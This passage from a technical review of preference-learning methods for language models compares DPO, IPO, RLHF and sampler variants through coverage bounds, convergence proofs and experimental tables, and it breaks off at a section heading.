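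The same can happen by chance in a small dataset, since an arm with an 80 per cent chance of winning each duel will win its first three about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model. Its rewards then stay finite even when one response has won every comparison.

They also trained policies on three arms, a, b and c, with one comparison of each pair. Arm a beat the other two, and b beat c. DPO converged to always choosing a for every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. With a uniform reference policy, the IPO optimum is about (0.45, 0.32, 0.23) for β = 1 and (0.96, 0.03, 0.001) for β = 0.1.

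In another of their experiments, one arm never wins. DPO reduced its probability to zero at every β, while IPO kept it closer to the reference policy when the penalty was stronger. They expect such arms to be common in real data, because a small dataset contains many responses only once, and some of those will lose by chance. The dataset printed for this experiment has only two comparisons: a beat b in one, and b beat a in the other. Neither DPO nor IPO would move a uniform policy on those two, so the real dataset presumably also included a comparison that c lost.

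The last example has four arms and some cyclic preferences. Arm 4 beats each of the others in 75 per cent of comparisons, while arm 1 beats arm 2 in 99 per cent but usually loses to arms 3 and 4. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured arm 4 and DPO favoured arm 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to arm 1's near-certain win over arm 2. That explanation is doubtful if all pairs were equally common, because a Bradley–Terry fit to such data ranks the arms by their average win rates, so the exact DPO optimum also favours arm 4. The result probably depended on which comparisons the dataset contained or on how training ran.

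IPO limits how far apart the probabilities of two compared arms can move, but it doesn't determine how much probability goes to other arms. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show this in an appendix, with a uniform reference policy and a third arm that the data never include. If arm 1 always beats arm 2 and β = 0.5, the policies (0.73, 0.27, 0) and (0.073, 0.027, 0.9) both minimise the IPO loss, as do infinitely many others. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) likewise criticises both DPO and IPO for controlling the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each probability is from its reference value. IPO has a unique optimum only if the data can include every response that the policy can give.

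### Global and local coverage

The single-comparison example leaves DPO an easy excuse, because no method could learn much from one deterministic comparison. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, therefore asked whether DPO can still fail when preferences are noisy and it has learned the rewards of the responses in the data almost perfectly. They assume that the pairs come from the reference policy, and they define two conditions on how well it covers other policies:

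- Global coverage: for every policy π, every prompt x and every response y, the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) is at most C_glo. The policies include ones that always give the same response, so this amounts to requiring a reference probability of at least 1/C_glo for every response, even a terrible one.
- Local coverage: the same ratio is at most C_loc, but only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most k.

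If the reference policy gives arm 3 a probability of 0.001, as in the earlier table, C_glo is 1,000. With k = 0.1, a policy within the limit can choose arm 3 at most about 3.7 per cent of the time, so C_loc is about 37. With k = 1, C_loc is about 220.

To prove that DPO needs global coverage, Song and colleagues return to a reference policy that never chooses arm 3. Suppose the rewards implied by the DPO policy are 0.1 too low for both arm 1 and arm 2. This error doesn't affect the loss, because the difference between the two rewards is still correct. At β = 0.1, each arm then has e^(−1), or 37 per cent, of its probability under the optimal policy, and the other 63 per cent goes to arm 3. Because the reference policy never chooses arm 3, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity. The same thing can happen with IPO, because its loss also fixes only the ratio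 between the probabilities of arms 1 and 2.

They also prove that global coverage is enough for DPO, and that local coverage is enough for RLHF. Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy. The shortfall in the penalised objective, leaving out constant factors, is then at most

DPO: C_glo · √ε

RLHF: C_loc · √ε, with k = 2R/β,

where R is the largest size, positive or negative, that the reward model's scores can have. The proof has three steps:

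1. The trained policy is the best one for its own learned reward, so it can fall short of the true optimum only because that reward is wrong. The shortfall is at most the average error in the reward difference between a response from the optimal policy and one from the trained policy.
2. Training controls this error only for pairs from the reference policy. Each of the two responses may be up to C times as likely under its own policy as under the reference policy, so the average squared error grows by a factor of at most C². Taking the square root leaves C.
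3. DPO may end up with any policy, so C has to be the global constant. The RLHF policy can't gain more than 2R in learned reward by leaving the reference policy. Since it is optimal for the penalised objective, its KL divergence is at most 2R/β, and the local constant is enough.

The difference between the two methods comes from the limit on the reward. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could fail in the same way as DPO if the reward model gave arm 3 an unlimited score. They consider a limit realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implied reward has no natural limit. The limit also removes a weakness in the proof by Xu, Fu and colleagues, where PPO had an advantage only if some reference probabilities were exactly zero.

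The advantage of local coverage can still be small. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit k is 20. In the example where arm 3 has a reference probability of 0.001, even a policy that always chooses arm 3 has a KL divergence of only log 1,000, or 6.9. Every policy is therefore within the limit, and C_loc equals C_glo. At β = 0.5, k is 4 and C_loc is about 670, not much lower than the C_glo of 1,000. Song and colleagues warn that a bounded KL divergence can allow exponentially large probability ratios, and that RLHF's guarantee is useful only if C_loc is reasonably small.

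A bounded reward also limits the RLHF optimum more directly, since the optimum can't multiply any response's probability by more than e^(2R/β), however rare the response is. With R = 1, that factor is about 55 at β = 0.5, so arm 3 could rise from 0.001 to at most 0.055. At β = 0.1 it is about 490 million, which is too large to be a useful limit.

A weaker condition would require the data to cover only the policy the learner is trying to match. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this is enough for a different algorithm. According to Song and colleagues, that algorithm relies on explicit pessimism about poorly covered responses and would take too much computation for a language model. They conjecture that ordinary RLHF can't succeed under this condition, because a KL penalty isn't pessimistic enough.

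### Adding the KL penalty to DPO

If DPO fails because it lacks a penalty on its own responses, adding one should help. Song and colleagues add one in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs and uses new responses from the current policy to estimate and reduce the KL divergence from the reference policy. The new responses need no labels or reward scores, so HyPO can be used to test whether on-policy samples help even if they add no information about which responses are better. With a strict limit on the KL divergence, HyPO has the same kind of local-coverage guarantee as RLHF.

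They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and asked GPT-4 to judge the summaries. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

HyPO produced better summaries than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy. It also drifted less than DPO when the larger model was trained for five passes through the data instead of one. This is good evidence that unlabeled on-policy samples can help. They may not have been necessary, though, because a larger β or fewer training steps might also have reduced DPO's drift.

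They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO lowered its average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers, the length-corrected win rate rose from 26.0 per cent to 28.4 with DPO and 30.7 with HyPO. HyPO also penalised long responses here, so the KL penalty may not explain the whole difference. Generating the samples was also slow, and one pass through the data took 18 hours with HyPO and three with DPO.

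HyPO's win rate on summaries was still below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may not explain every advantage of online training, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

### When the data reveal something about unseen responses

Global coverage treats every response as unrelated to the others, which is too pessimistic if similar responses have similar rewards. Song and colleagues show this with three arms whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of the two features and that the data compare only arms 1 and 2. If arm 2 is better than arm 1 by 4.5, arm 3 must be better than arm 2 by the same amount, because arm 2 lies halfway between the others. (The weights they print are 10 and 1, which would make arm 3 the worst arm. Their argument needs the opposite order.)

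They tested this in a bandit with 100 arms and 16 features. The dataset contained 10,000 noisy comparisons among the first 50 arms, which together provided information about all 16 features but did not include the best arm. DPO and training against a reward model both made the best arm more likely, even as the winning responses in the data became less likely on average, much as in the hundred-token bandit.

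They then removed the features and gave each of 500 arms an independent reward. The data covered only half of the arms and gave no information about the rewards of the other half, yet DPO raised the average probability of those unseen arms. This supports their warning that DPO can favour unseen responses without good reason. The result is surprising, though, because under plain gradient descent from a uniform policy, unseen arms with separate scores can only lose probability overall. The rise must depend on something else in the set-up, such as the starting policy or the optimiser.

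### Loss curvature and coverage in one bound

Poor coverage isn't the only reason that a low loss can hide a bad policy. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, derive a bound that also takes account of the shape of the loss. Their analysis includes DPO, which uses a logistic loss, and IPO, which uses a squared one. Let Δ be the amount by which the policy's loss exceeds the minimum. They prove that

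average KL(π_opt ‖ π) ≤ √(Δ/c) + √(CΔ/c) + (e^R / 2) · CΔ/c.

For DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences, π_opt is the usual optimum of the penalised objective. The other quantities are:

- c, the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply it rises as the policy moves away from the optimum.
- C, the coverage constant. It limits how much larger the average squared error in the policy's log-probabilities can be on π_opt's responses than on the responses in the data.
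- R, a limit on the gap between the log-ratios of two responses. For DPO, the log-ratio is log(π/π_ref).

The second and third terms of the bound depend on C/c, so ten times less curvature increases those terms as much as ten times worse coverage. With enough curvature, a small excess loss implies a small error in the policy. A squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)) flattens as z grows. It is 0.0067 at z = 5 and 0.00005 at z = 10, so a large change in the policy barely affects the loss once a pair is well separated.

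This definition of coverage accounts for similarities between responses. In the bandit with 16 features, C can be finite even though half of the arms are missing from the data. If each arm has its own score, errors on missing arms don't show up in the data, so no finite C exists. The bound therefore doesn't contradict the three-arm failure. It also assumes that some policy in the policy class minimises the expected loss on every possible pair, which is a strong requirement for a real language model.

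Agarwal and colleagues tested their analysis by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts. They compared the two losses with and without the reference policy in the log-ratio, and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to judge the summaries.

| Loss | Reference policy in the loss | β | Estimated R | Reported c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | Yes | 0.1 | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | No | 0.1 | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
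| Squared (IPO) | Yes | 0.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | No | 0.5 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

Both versions of the logistic loss improved the summaries for about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. The squared loss improved them at a similar rate and stayed stable, and it did slightly but consistently better with the reference policy than without it. Winning and losing responses both became less likely under either loss, but their likelihood fell far more steeply under the logistic loss.

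The reported curvatures appear to leave out a factor of β², because they match the curvature with respect to βz instead of z. Including that factor would make c about 0.0000066 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO, an even larger contrast. The result agrees with the theory, but the bound can't predict the size of DPO's collapse. With R = 73, e^R is about 5 × 10³¹, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. IPO's stability could also come from its finite target for the gap between two responses.

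The experiment varied the loss but not the dataset, so it doesn't test the effect of coverage. Training was also unusually long, at 20,000 steps of 32 pairs, or about seven passes through the dataset. DPO reached its best result during the first pass, which takes about 2,900 steps, and stopping at the end of that pass would have avoided the worst of the collapse.

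## Which pairs to compare: sampling rules for DPO on twenty arms

The logistic loss is flat on well-separated pairs. One remedy is to replace it with IPO's squared loss, and another is to keep it but sample those pairs more often. Shi and colleagues worked out how much more often to sample them in a bandit where each arm has its own score, and tested the resulting rates on twenty simulated arms and in language models.

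### Three samplers

For any two responses, Shi and colleagues define the error

δ(y, y′) = (r(y) − r(y′)) − (r̂(y) − r̂(y′)),

where r̂ is DPO's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref). When δ is zero for every pair, the policy is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. An error of δ changes the odds between two responses by a factor of e^(δ/β), so it does more damage when β is small. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.07 doubles the odds or halves them.

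They compare three samplers:

- The uniform sampler draws both responses at random and gives every arm the same chance.
- The reward-guided sampler (DPO-Mix-R) combines uniform pairs with contrasting pairs. In a contrasting pair, the chance of drawing an arm is proportional to e^r for one response and to e^(−r) for the other, so a good response tends to meet a bad one.
- The policy-guided sampler (DPO-Mix-P) replaces r with the implied reward r̂, since a real learner doesn't know r.

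The main analysis computes exact gradients from the true win probability of every pair, so the samplers can differ only in how quickly gradient descent reaches the optimum.

### How the inverse slope removes the linear error

The DPO gradient doesn't contain δ itself. For each pair, it contains the difference between the true win probability and the one that the policy implies:

Δ(y, y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) − σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)).

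The argument for the mixed samplers then has five steps:

1. Each update changes an arm's implied reward by a multiple of the sum of Δ(y, y′) over all opponents y′, with each term weighted by how often the sampler draws that pair.
2. When the error is small, Δ is roughly σ′ · δ, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function at that pair's reward gap. The slope is 0.25 for two equally good responses and 0.197 for a gap of 1. Under uniform sampling, the same error therefore produces a weaker correction in pairs with a larger gap.
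3. If the sampler draws each pair in proportion to 1/σ′, the slope cancels and each term becomes simply δ.
4. For any third arm y″, δ(y, y″) − δ(y′, y″) equals δ(y, y′). Summing over all the arms, the update changes the gap between y and y′ by an amount proportional to the number of arms times δ(y, y′).
5. With a learning rate of 1/(β² × number of arms), this change is exactly δ(y, y′), which removes the error. What remains comes from the curvature of the logistic function and is proportional to the square of the old errors.

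The mixed samplers produce the right weights because 1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z). Uniform pairs supply the constant 2, and contrasting pairs supply the other two terms, since e^(r(y)) times e^(−r(y′)) is e raised to the reward gap. The reward-guided sampler uses the slope of σ at the true gap, while the policy-guided sampler uses the slope at the implied gap, which approaches the true gap during training.

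For rewards between 0 and 1 and a policy that starts at the reference policy, Shi and colleagues prove these limits on the error after T updates:

| Sampler | Limit on the error | At T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.588^T | 0.07 |
| Reward-guided | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Policy-guided | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The uniform sampler's limit shrinks by a constant factor at each update, which is called linear convergence. The other two limits have quadratic convergence, in which each error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one, so the number of correct digits about doubles with each update.

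An upper limit alone can't show that the uniform sampler is slower, because the sampler might do better than its limit. Shi and colleagues therefore construct a bandit with three arms, rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1, and a uniform reference policy. They prove that uniform sampling converges only linearly here, for any β and any learning rate up to twice the one above. The three reward gaps have slopes of 0.243, 0.224 and 0.197, and no single learning rate can cancel the error for all of them. With two arms there would be only one gap, and a learning rate matched to its slope would cancel the error.

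The table shows how large the difference is when exact updates on these three arms start from the reference policy. It gives the largest error over all pairs.

| Updates | Uniform | Reward-guided | Policy-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0034 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The uniform and policy-guided samplers take the same first step, because all implied rewards start at zero. After that, each update with uniform sampling reduces the error to about 17 per cent of its previous value. The reward-guided sampler has the best theoretical limit but overshoots at first, and it stays behind the policy-guided sampler in this example.

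With exact gradients, drawing a pair twice as often has the same effect as doubling its weight in the loss. A learner whose offline dataset covers every pair could therefore get the fast rate without new responses, by reweighting its pairs with policy-guided weights recomputed as the policy changes. The theorem is about how much each pair should count, regardless of the age or source of the responses.

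### What noise does to the fast rate

Real training estimates the gradient from a sample of pairs. Shi and colleagues model this by adding random noise of scale s to the gradient. If s is below 1/576, both mixed samplers bring the typical error below 14s after about log₂(1/s) updates. For s = 0.001, the typical error is below 0.014 after nine updates. This guarantee no longer includes the squaring of the error, because the noise soon outweighs the remaining error.

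To get this guarantee, the policy-guided sampler must also discard some contrasting pairs. When a pair's implied gap exceeds 1, the sampler discards it with a probability that rises with the gap. Otherwise, a policy that noise has pushed too far could give some pairs too much weight. Shi and colleagues have no matching lower bound for uniform sampling with noise and leave it as an open problem, so their proof of a separation between the samplers holds only for exact gradients.

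### The twenty-arm simulations

Shi and colleagues simulated both cases with 20 arms, drawing the rewards from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They set β to 3, ran 100 updates with exact gradients and 3,000 with noisy ones, and measured the sum of the absolute errors over all pairs.

With exact gradients, both mixed samplers reduced the error far faster than the uniform sampler, until the error reached the limit of numerical precision. With noisy gradients, they still did better, but by less, and sampling noise kept the error from falling below a certain level. Repeated runs on other bandits gave the same ranking.

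They also tested the two parts of each mixture separately. The contrasting pairs mattered more than the uniform ones, but training on contrasting pairs alone gave no stable advantage. In theory, this may be because it drops the constant 2 from the weight of a pair, leaving e^z + e^(−z), which doesn't match 1/σ′. Pairs with a large gap then get too much weight compared with close ones, and the slopes no longer cancel.

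The theorem requires all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, but the simulations draw 20 rewards from a normal distribution, and the best and worst are usually about 3.7 apart. At that gap, the slope of the logistic function is about a tenth of its value at zero, so uniform sampling is at a much greater disadvantage than it would be under the theorem's conditions. The simulations are therefore useful evidence that the mixed samplers work outside the proven range, but the size of their advantage may not carry over to bandits with rewards between 0 and 1.

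A β of 3 is also a strong penalty. Even with a gap of 3.7, the optimum raises the odds of the best arm against the worst by a factor of only 3.4, so the policy never has to move far from the reference policy. In the hundred-token bandit of Tajwar and colleagues, the policy had to find responses that the reference policy almost never gave, and the simulations can't show whether a mixed sampler would help there.

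### Offline and on-policy DPO as uniform sampling

Sampling uniformly from a language model's possible outputs is impractical because nearly all of them are gibberish. To adapt the theory, Shi and colleagues show that the policy's shortfall in the penalised objective is at most the average of δ over pairs with one response from the optimal policy and one from the current policy. Errors on responses that neither policy gives therefore hardly matter, which justifies replacing the uniform distribution with one that favours likely responses. Shi and colleagues use a power of the current policy.

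In this scheme, offline DPO with pairs from the reference policy and on-policy DPO both correspond to the uniform sampler. Each draws its two responses independently from the same distribution, so neither has the contrast between distributions that gives the fast rate. They differ only in which responses they sample more often. If this is right, sampling from the current policy isn't enough by itself to turn linear convergence into quadratic.

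That conclusion is limited because the analysis assumes exact win probabilities, so it can't measure any benefit from better data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), for example, proves that repeated on-policy rounds can need far fewer labels than offline training. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that they neglect exploration, which matters when the set of responses is too large to sample evenly.

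The fast rate is also lost when the distribution changes, at least when each arm has its own score. If the base distribution gives arm y a probability of μ(y), every correction to that arm is multiplied by μ(y). Step 5 above then fails, because one learning rate can't remove the errors of common and rare arms at the same time. If it removes the whole error of an arm with a probability of 0.70 in one update, an arm with a probability of 0.05 still has about 93 per cent of its error. The practical sampler still corrects for the slope of the logistic function, but its quadratic rate is proven only for uniform weights.

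The same scheme covers two methods from *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. The first pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and Shi and colleagues treat it as the contrasting half of the policy-guided sampler. The second pairs the best and worst of several responses from the current policy, which approximates the contrasting half of the reward-guided sampler. Neither method includes the uniform half.

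### Logit mixing

The practical version of the policy-guided sampler mixes two kinds of pairs. In one kind, both responses come from the current policy π. In the other, the two responses come from distributions proportional to

π^(3/2) · π_ref^(−1/2) and π^(1/2) · π_ref^(1/2).

To sample from such products, Shi and colleagues use logit mixing. At each token, both models score every possible next token, and the sampler adds the scores, weighted by the exponents. Suppose the reference policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and training has changed them to 0.6 and 0.4. The first product gives 0.69 and 0.31, which extends the change made by training. The second gives 0.5 and 0.5, which undoes half of it. The labeller therefore compares a response from an exaggerated version of the current policy with one from a version closer to the reference policy.

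Always choosing the token with the highest mixed score is the same as always choosing the token with the highest product of the two models' probabilities. With random sampling, the method only approximates the product over whole responses, because the probabilities must sum to one at every token.

### Results in two language models

Shi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on prompts from Safe-RLHF, a safety dataset, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Iterative-Prompt, a set of general instructions. Each dataset had 10,000 training prompts and 2,000 test prompts. In each of three training iterations, the sampler generated new pairs, a reward model labelled them, and the policy was trained on them for two passes. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the final model beat the reference model, with the spread over three runs.

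| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy (vanilla DPO) | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 79.0 ± 0.9 |
| Both from the current policy (on-policy DPO) | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 0.9 |
| One from each | 78.7 ± 0.2 | 82.1 ± 1.3 |
| Policy-guided mixture | 80.7 ± 0.8 | 84.4 ± 1.7 |

The mixture came first on both datasets, but its lead over on-policy DPO on Iterative-Prompt was smaller than the spread between the mixture's own runs. The lead on Safe-RLHF was clearer. The ranking also changed during training. After the second iteration on Iterative-Prompt, the method that takes one response from each policy led with 80.3 per cent, against 77.7 per cent for the mixture.

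Moving from the reference policy to the current one added 5.0 and 4.5 points, while moving from on-policy DPO to the mixture added only 2.4 and 0.9. The larger gain is the one that the convergence theory doesn't predict, since it puts vanilla and on-policy DPO in the same class. It is also useful evidence about on-policy data in general, because all the methods got new labels from the same reward model in every iteration. The gain can't come from fresher labels alone, as it could in many other comparisons. (The on-policy samples were new only at the start of each iteration and grew stale during the two passes.)

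The reward model that labelled the training pairs also scored the final responses. This fits the aim of imitating a bandit with a known reward, but the results can't show whether people would prefer the new responses. Shi and colleagues recognise that reward-model scores aren't enough and say they lacked the resources for public benchmarks.

For Iterative-Prompt, Shi and colleagues also departed from the theory by training only on contrasting pairs, although in their own simulations they found no stable advantage without the uniform half. The theory sets the share of contrasting pairs from a reward margin, a number that multiplies reward differences before they become label probabilities. They used a margin of 1 for Iterative-Prompt, which implies about 61 per cent contrasting pairs, and a margin of 4 for Safe-RLHF, which implies about 96 per cent. The shares they used were 100 and 70 per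 cent respectively, so they may have swapped the two values. They didn't tune these settings extensively, and a closer match to the theory might have changed the lead.

### A similar sampler from a different argument

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) derives almost the same sampler without assuming that each response has its own score. The gradient of the penalised objective weights each on-policy pair by its error δ, but the gradient of the DPO loss weights it by Δ, the error in the win probability. *PILAF* draws pairs from the current policy and corrects for the inverse slope, which makes the two gradients point in the same direction, apart from a second-order error.

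This gives on-policy sampling a role it doesn't have in Shi and colleagues' analysis. The current policy is the right base distribution because the penalised objective averages over the policy's own responses. Sampling from it doesn't guarantee fast convergence, though, because the probability of good but rare responses still rises slowly under that objective.

PILAF draws both responses from the current policy in half of the pairs. In the other half, it mixes the logits of the current and reference policies, with respective weights of 1 + β and −β for one response and 1 − β and β for the other. At β = 0.1, the logits for the first response go beyond the current policy's by a tenth of the difference between the current and reference logits. Shi and colleagues go beyond them by half of that difference.

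Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. A separate reward model labelled the responses and was given only two at a time. In the online runs, every method used newly generated and labelled responses at every training step, so the methods didn't differ in the age of their samples.

| Sampler | Reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
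| Both from the current policy | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight by implied reward | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference policy | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

PILAF achieved almost the same reward as ordinary on-policy sampling, with a much smaller divergence from the reference policy. In a second experiment, where each method collected one large batch of pairs before training on it, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward in about 40 per cent less training time. Its pairs take one and a half times as much computation to generate on average, because half of them need both models. As in the experiments of Shi and colleagues, the same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, and the tables give no spread between runs.

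PILAF's even split between the two kinds of pairs is also an approximation. In the theory, the split depends on the product of two normalising constants. Feng and colleagues set both constants to 1, arguing that implied rewards are close to zero when β is small. But a KL divergence of 15 at β = 0.1 means an average implied reward of 1.5, which makes the first constant at least e^1.5, or about 4.5. The product is never below 1, so the correct split would have at least as many contrasting pairs as PILAF uses, and possibly many more.

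### Choosing pairs by reward margin

A developer who already has a dataset can choose which of its pairs to train on. Some earlier methods select pairs with a large difference in reward-model scores. Others select pairs with a small difference in the reward implied by the policy, on the grounds that the policy hasn't yet learned to separate the two responses. These rules often disagree. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines them by subtracting the implied margin from the reward model's margin to get a pair's "alignment potential", which is high when the reward model's margin is large and the implied margin is close to zero.

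They justify the rule with a bandit in which the learner updates on one pair at a time. The uniform sampler picks the pair at random, and the "adversarial" sampler picks the one with the largest error |δ|. Each arm's error is its implied reward minus its true reward, and V is the variance of these errors across the arms. With the best learning rate, an update on a pair moves both arms' errors to their midpoint. If three arms have errors of 0, 0.5 and 1, updating on the first and third sets all three to 0.5. No further updates are needed, because only differences between errors matter. In this example, a uniformly drawn pair removes a third of V on average, partly because the sampler sometimes draws the same arm twice.

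In general, an update reduces V by the squared difference between the two errors, divided by twice the number of arms. That squared difference averages 2V over random pairs but is at least 4V for the pair with the largest error, so the adversarial sampler needs less than half as many updates.

Huang and colleagues checked this on ten arms with rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, using β = 0.1 and averaging over ten runs. The uniform sampler needed about six times as many updates. This is plausible because, when ten errors are evenly spaced, the first update removes nearly half of V if it uses the pair with the largest gap, but only a tenth if it uses a random pair. Both samplers still converged linearly.

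Their rule and the mixed samplers seem to conflict because they have different purposes. The mixed samplers draw a pair more often as its implied gap grows, to compensate for the weak gradient of well-separated pairs. In the proof by Huang and colleagues, the best learning rate is proportional to the inverse slope, so it already makes that correction for whichever pair the sampler picks. The sampler can then concentrate on the pairs with the most left to learn.

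The bandit's adversarial sampler needs the true rewards, and anyone who had those could write down the optimum. With a fitted reward model, the largest apparent errors may be the reward model's own mistakes. In one example, a prompt asks for the name of Zulu soldiers, and the right answer is "No answer" because the accompanying text doesn't give it. The reward model scores a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the language model's margin is 5.5 in favor of the right one. The signed error is therefore 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset average, so the adversarial rule would select this pair early. Alignment potential subtracts the size of the language model's margin from the size of the reward model's, ignoring which answer each favors. It gives this pair 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

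In their language-model experiments, Huang and colleagues took existing datasets whose responses came from the starting models and kept the 40 per cent of pairs with the highest alignment potential. They trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token as its implied reward. Training on these pairs rather than a random 40 per cent raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9B. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a model as judge, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. These results are stronger evidence than the win rates of Shi and colleagues because the judges were not the reward model that had labelled the pairs.

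The metric in these experiments differs slightly from the one in the theory. DPO's implied rewards are all zero before training starts, so Huang and colleagues used SimPO's version instead, and they had to tune the relative weight of the two margins. The results still show that choosing better pairs can improve training on offline data without new responses from the policy.

A large margin isn't enough if both responses are poor. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the dataset must also contain high-reward responses, because DPO gets no direct signal to make missing responses more likely. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) finds that performance improves with the quality of the winning response, but that the losing response works best when its reward is about two standard deviations below the average. Its recipe uses the best of all the sampled responses as the winner and the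 worst of five random ones as the loser.

The source of the responses also affects the margins. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses reward models trained on pairs that include the best of N samples. Raising N widens the learned margin between every two responses, while changing the sampling distribution can widen particular margins. The margin between two responses grows faster with N when that distribution often produces responses of intermediate quality. A developer can therefore influence which distinctions the reward model learns best by choosing which model writes the responses or filtering them before selecting the best.

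## Repeated rounds of on-policy data: how coverage improves

The convergence theory of Shi and colleagues leaves out any benefit from better data, which could matter a great deal when labels are noisy and few. Kim, Yun, Lee and Jun study this benefit in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They track how coverage changes as a learner keeps drawing new pairs from its latest policy, whereas Song and colleagues treated coverage as a fixed property of the reference policy.

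### The policy and the measure of coverage

The setting is a contextual bandit with Bradley–Terry preferences. Each response has d features, φ(x, y), and the policy adjusts the reference policy with d weights, θ:

π_θ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y)) / Z(x).

The reference policy has θ = 0. The target is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, and its weights θ* are within distance R of zero.

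In each round, the learner draws n pairs from the current policy, gets labels from the true preference source, and finds the weights with the lowest DPO loss on those pairs. It then discards the pairs and draws new ones from the new policy. The loss uses the original reference policy in every round, so the target stays the same.

Kim and colleagues measure coverage by how much the features vary among a policy's responses to the same prompt. A policy's coverage of the target is the smallest number c such that every weighted sum of features varies at most c times as much under the target as under the policy. Lower is better, and the target's coverage of itself is 1. Pairs that repeat the same response don't help because they contain no variation. Let cov(ρ) be the worst coverage among policies whose weights lie within distance ρ of θ*. cov(ρ) is at most e^(2ρ), and can be much less when responses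 share features.

### Why a good round makes the next one better

The proof follows the error through one round:

1. The DPO loss is a maximum-likelihood fit to the labels. With n pairs, the average squared error in the predicted win probabilities is about d/n, on pairs like those in the batch.
2. If rewards are bounded, the logistic function is never too flat, so a small error in win probabilities means a small error in reward gaps.
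3. Both responses come from the same policy, so the average squared error in the gaps is twice the variance of the reward error under that policy.
4. Under the target, this variance can be larger by a factor of at most cov(ρ), where ρ is the current policy's distance from the target.

The new distance therefore satisfies

ρ_new² ≤ ξ · cov(ρ_old),

where ξ is proportional to 1/n, apart from a logarithm. If the batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the target. Its coverage is then better, which reduces the next error further. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

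The table shows the bound on the distance for a policy that starts at ρ = 3, using the worst case cov(ρ) = e^(2ρ). For the largest batch, n, ξ equals 0.01.

| Pairs per round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 3 | 2.01 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| n/2 | 3 | 2.84 | 2.42 | 1.59 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| n/4 | 3 | 4.02 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

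With full batches, the distance soon settles near 0.11, and more rounds of the same size barely reduce it. With half as many pairs, progress is slow at first and then speeds up as coverage improves. With a quarter as many, the bound gets worse in the first round, so the theory no longer guarantees that training will succeed, although it still might.

In the same example, a learner that fitted all 5n pairs from the starting policy would have a bound of 0.90. It would need about 315n pairs to match the bound of 0.11.

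These batch sizes are far too large to serve as practical advice. With three arms, β = 0.1 and otherwise favourable values, the theorem's constants give an n of about 400 million pairs. The result is useful for understanding how the number of pairs grows with coverage, but not for estimating how many a developer needs.

### The separation from offline learning

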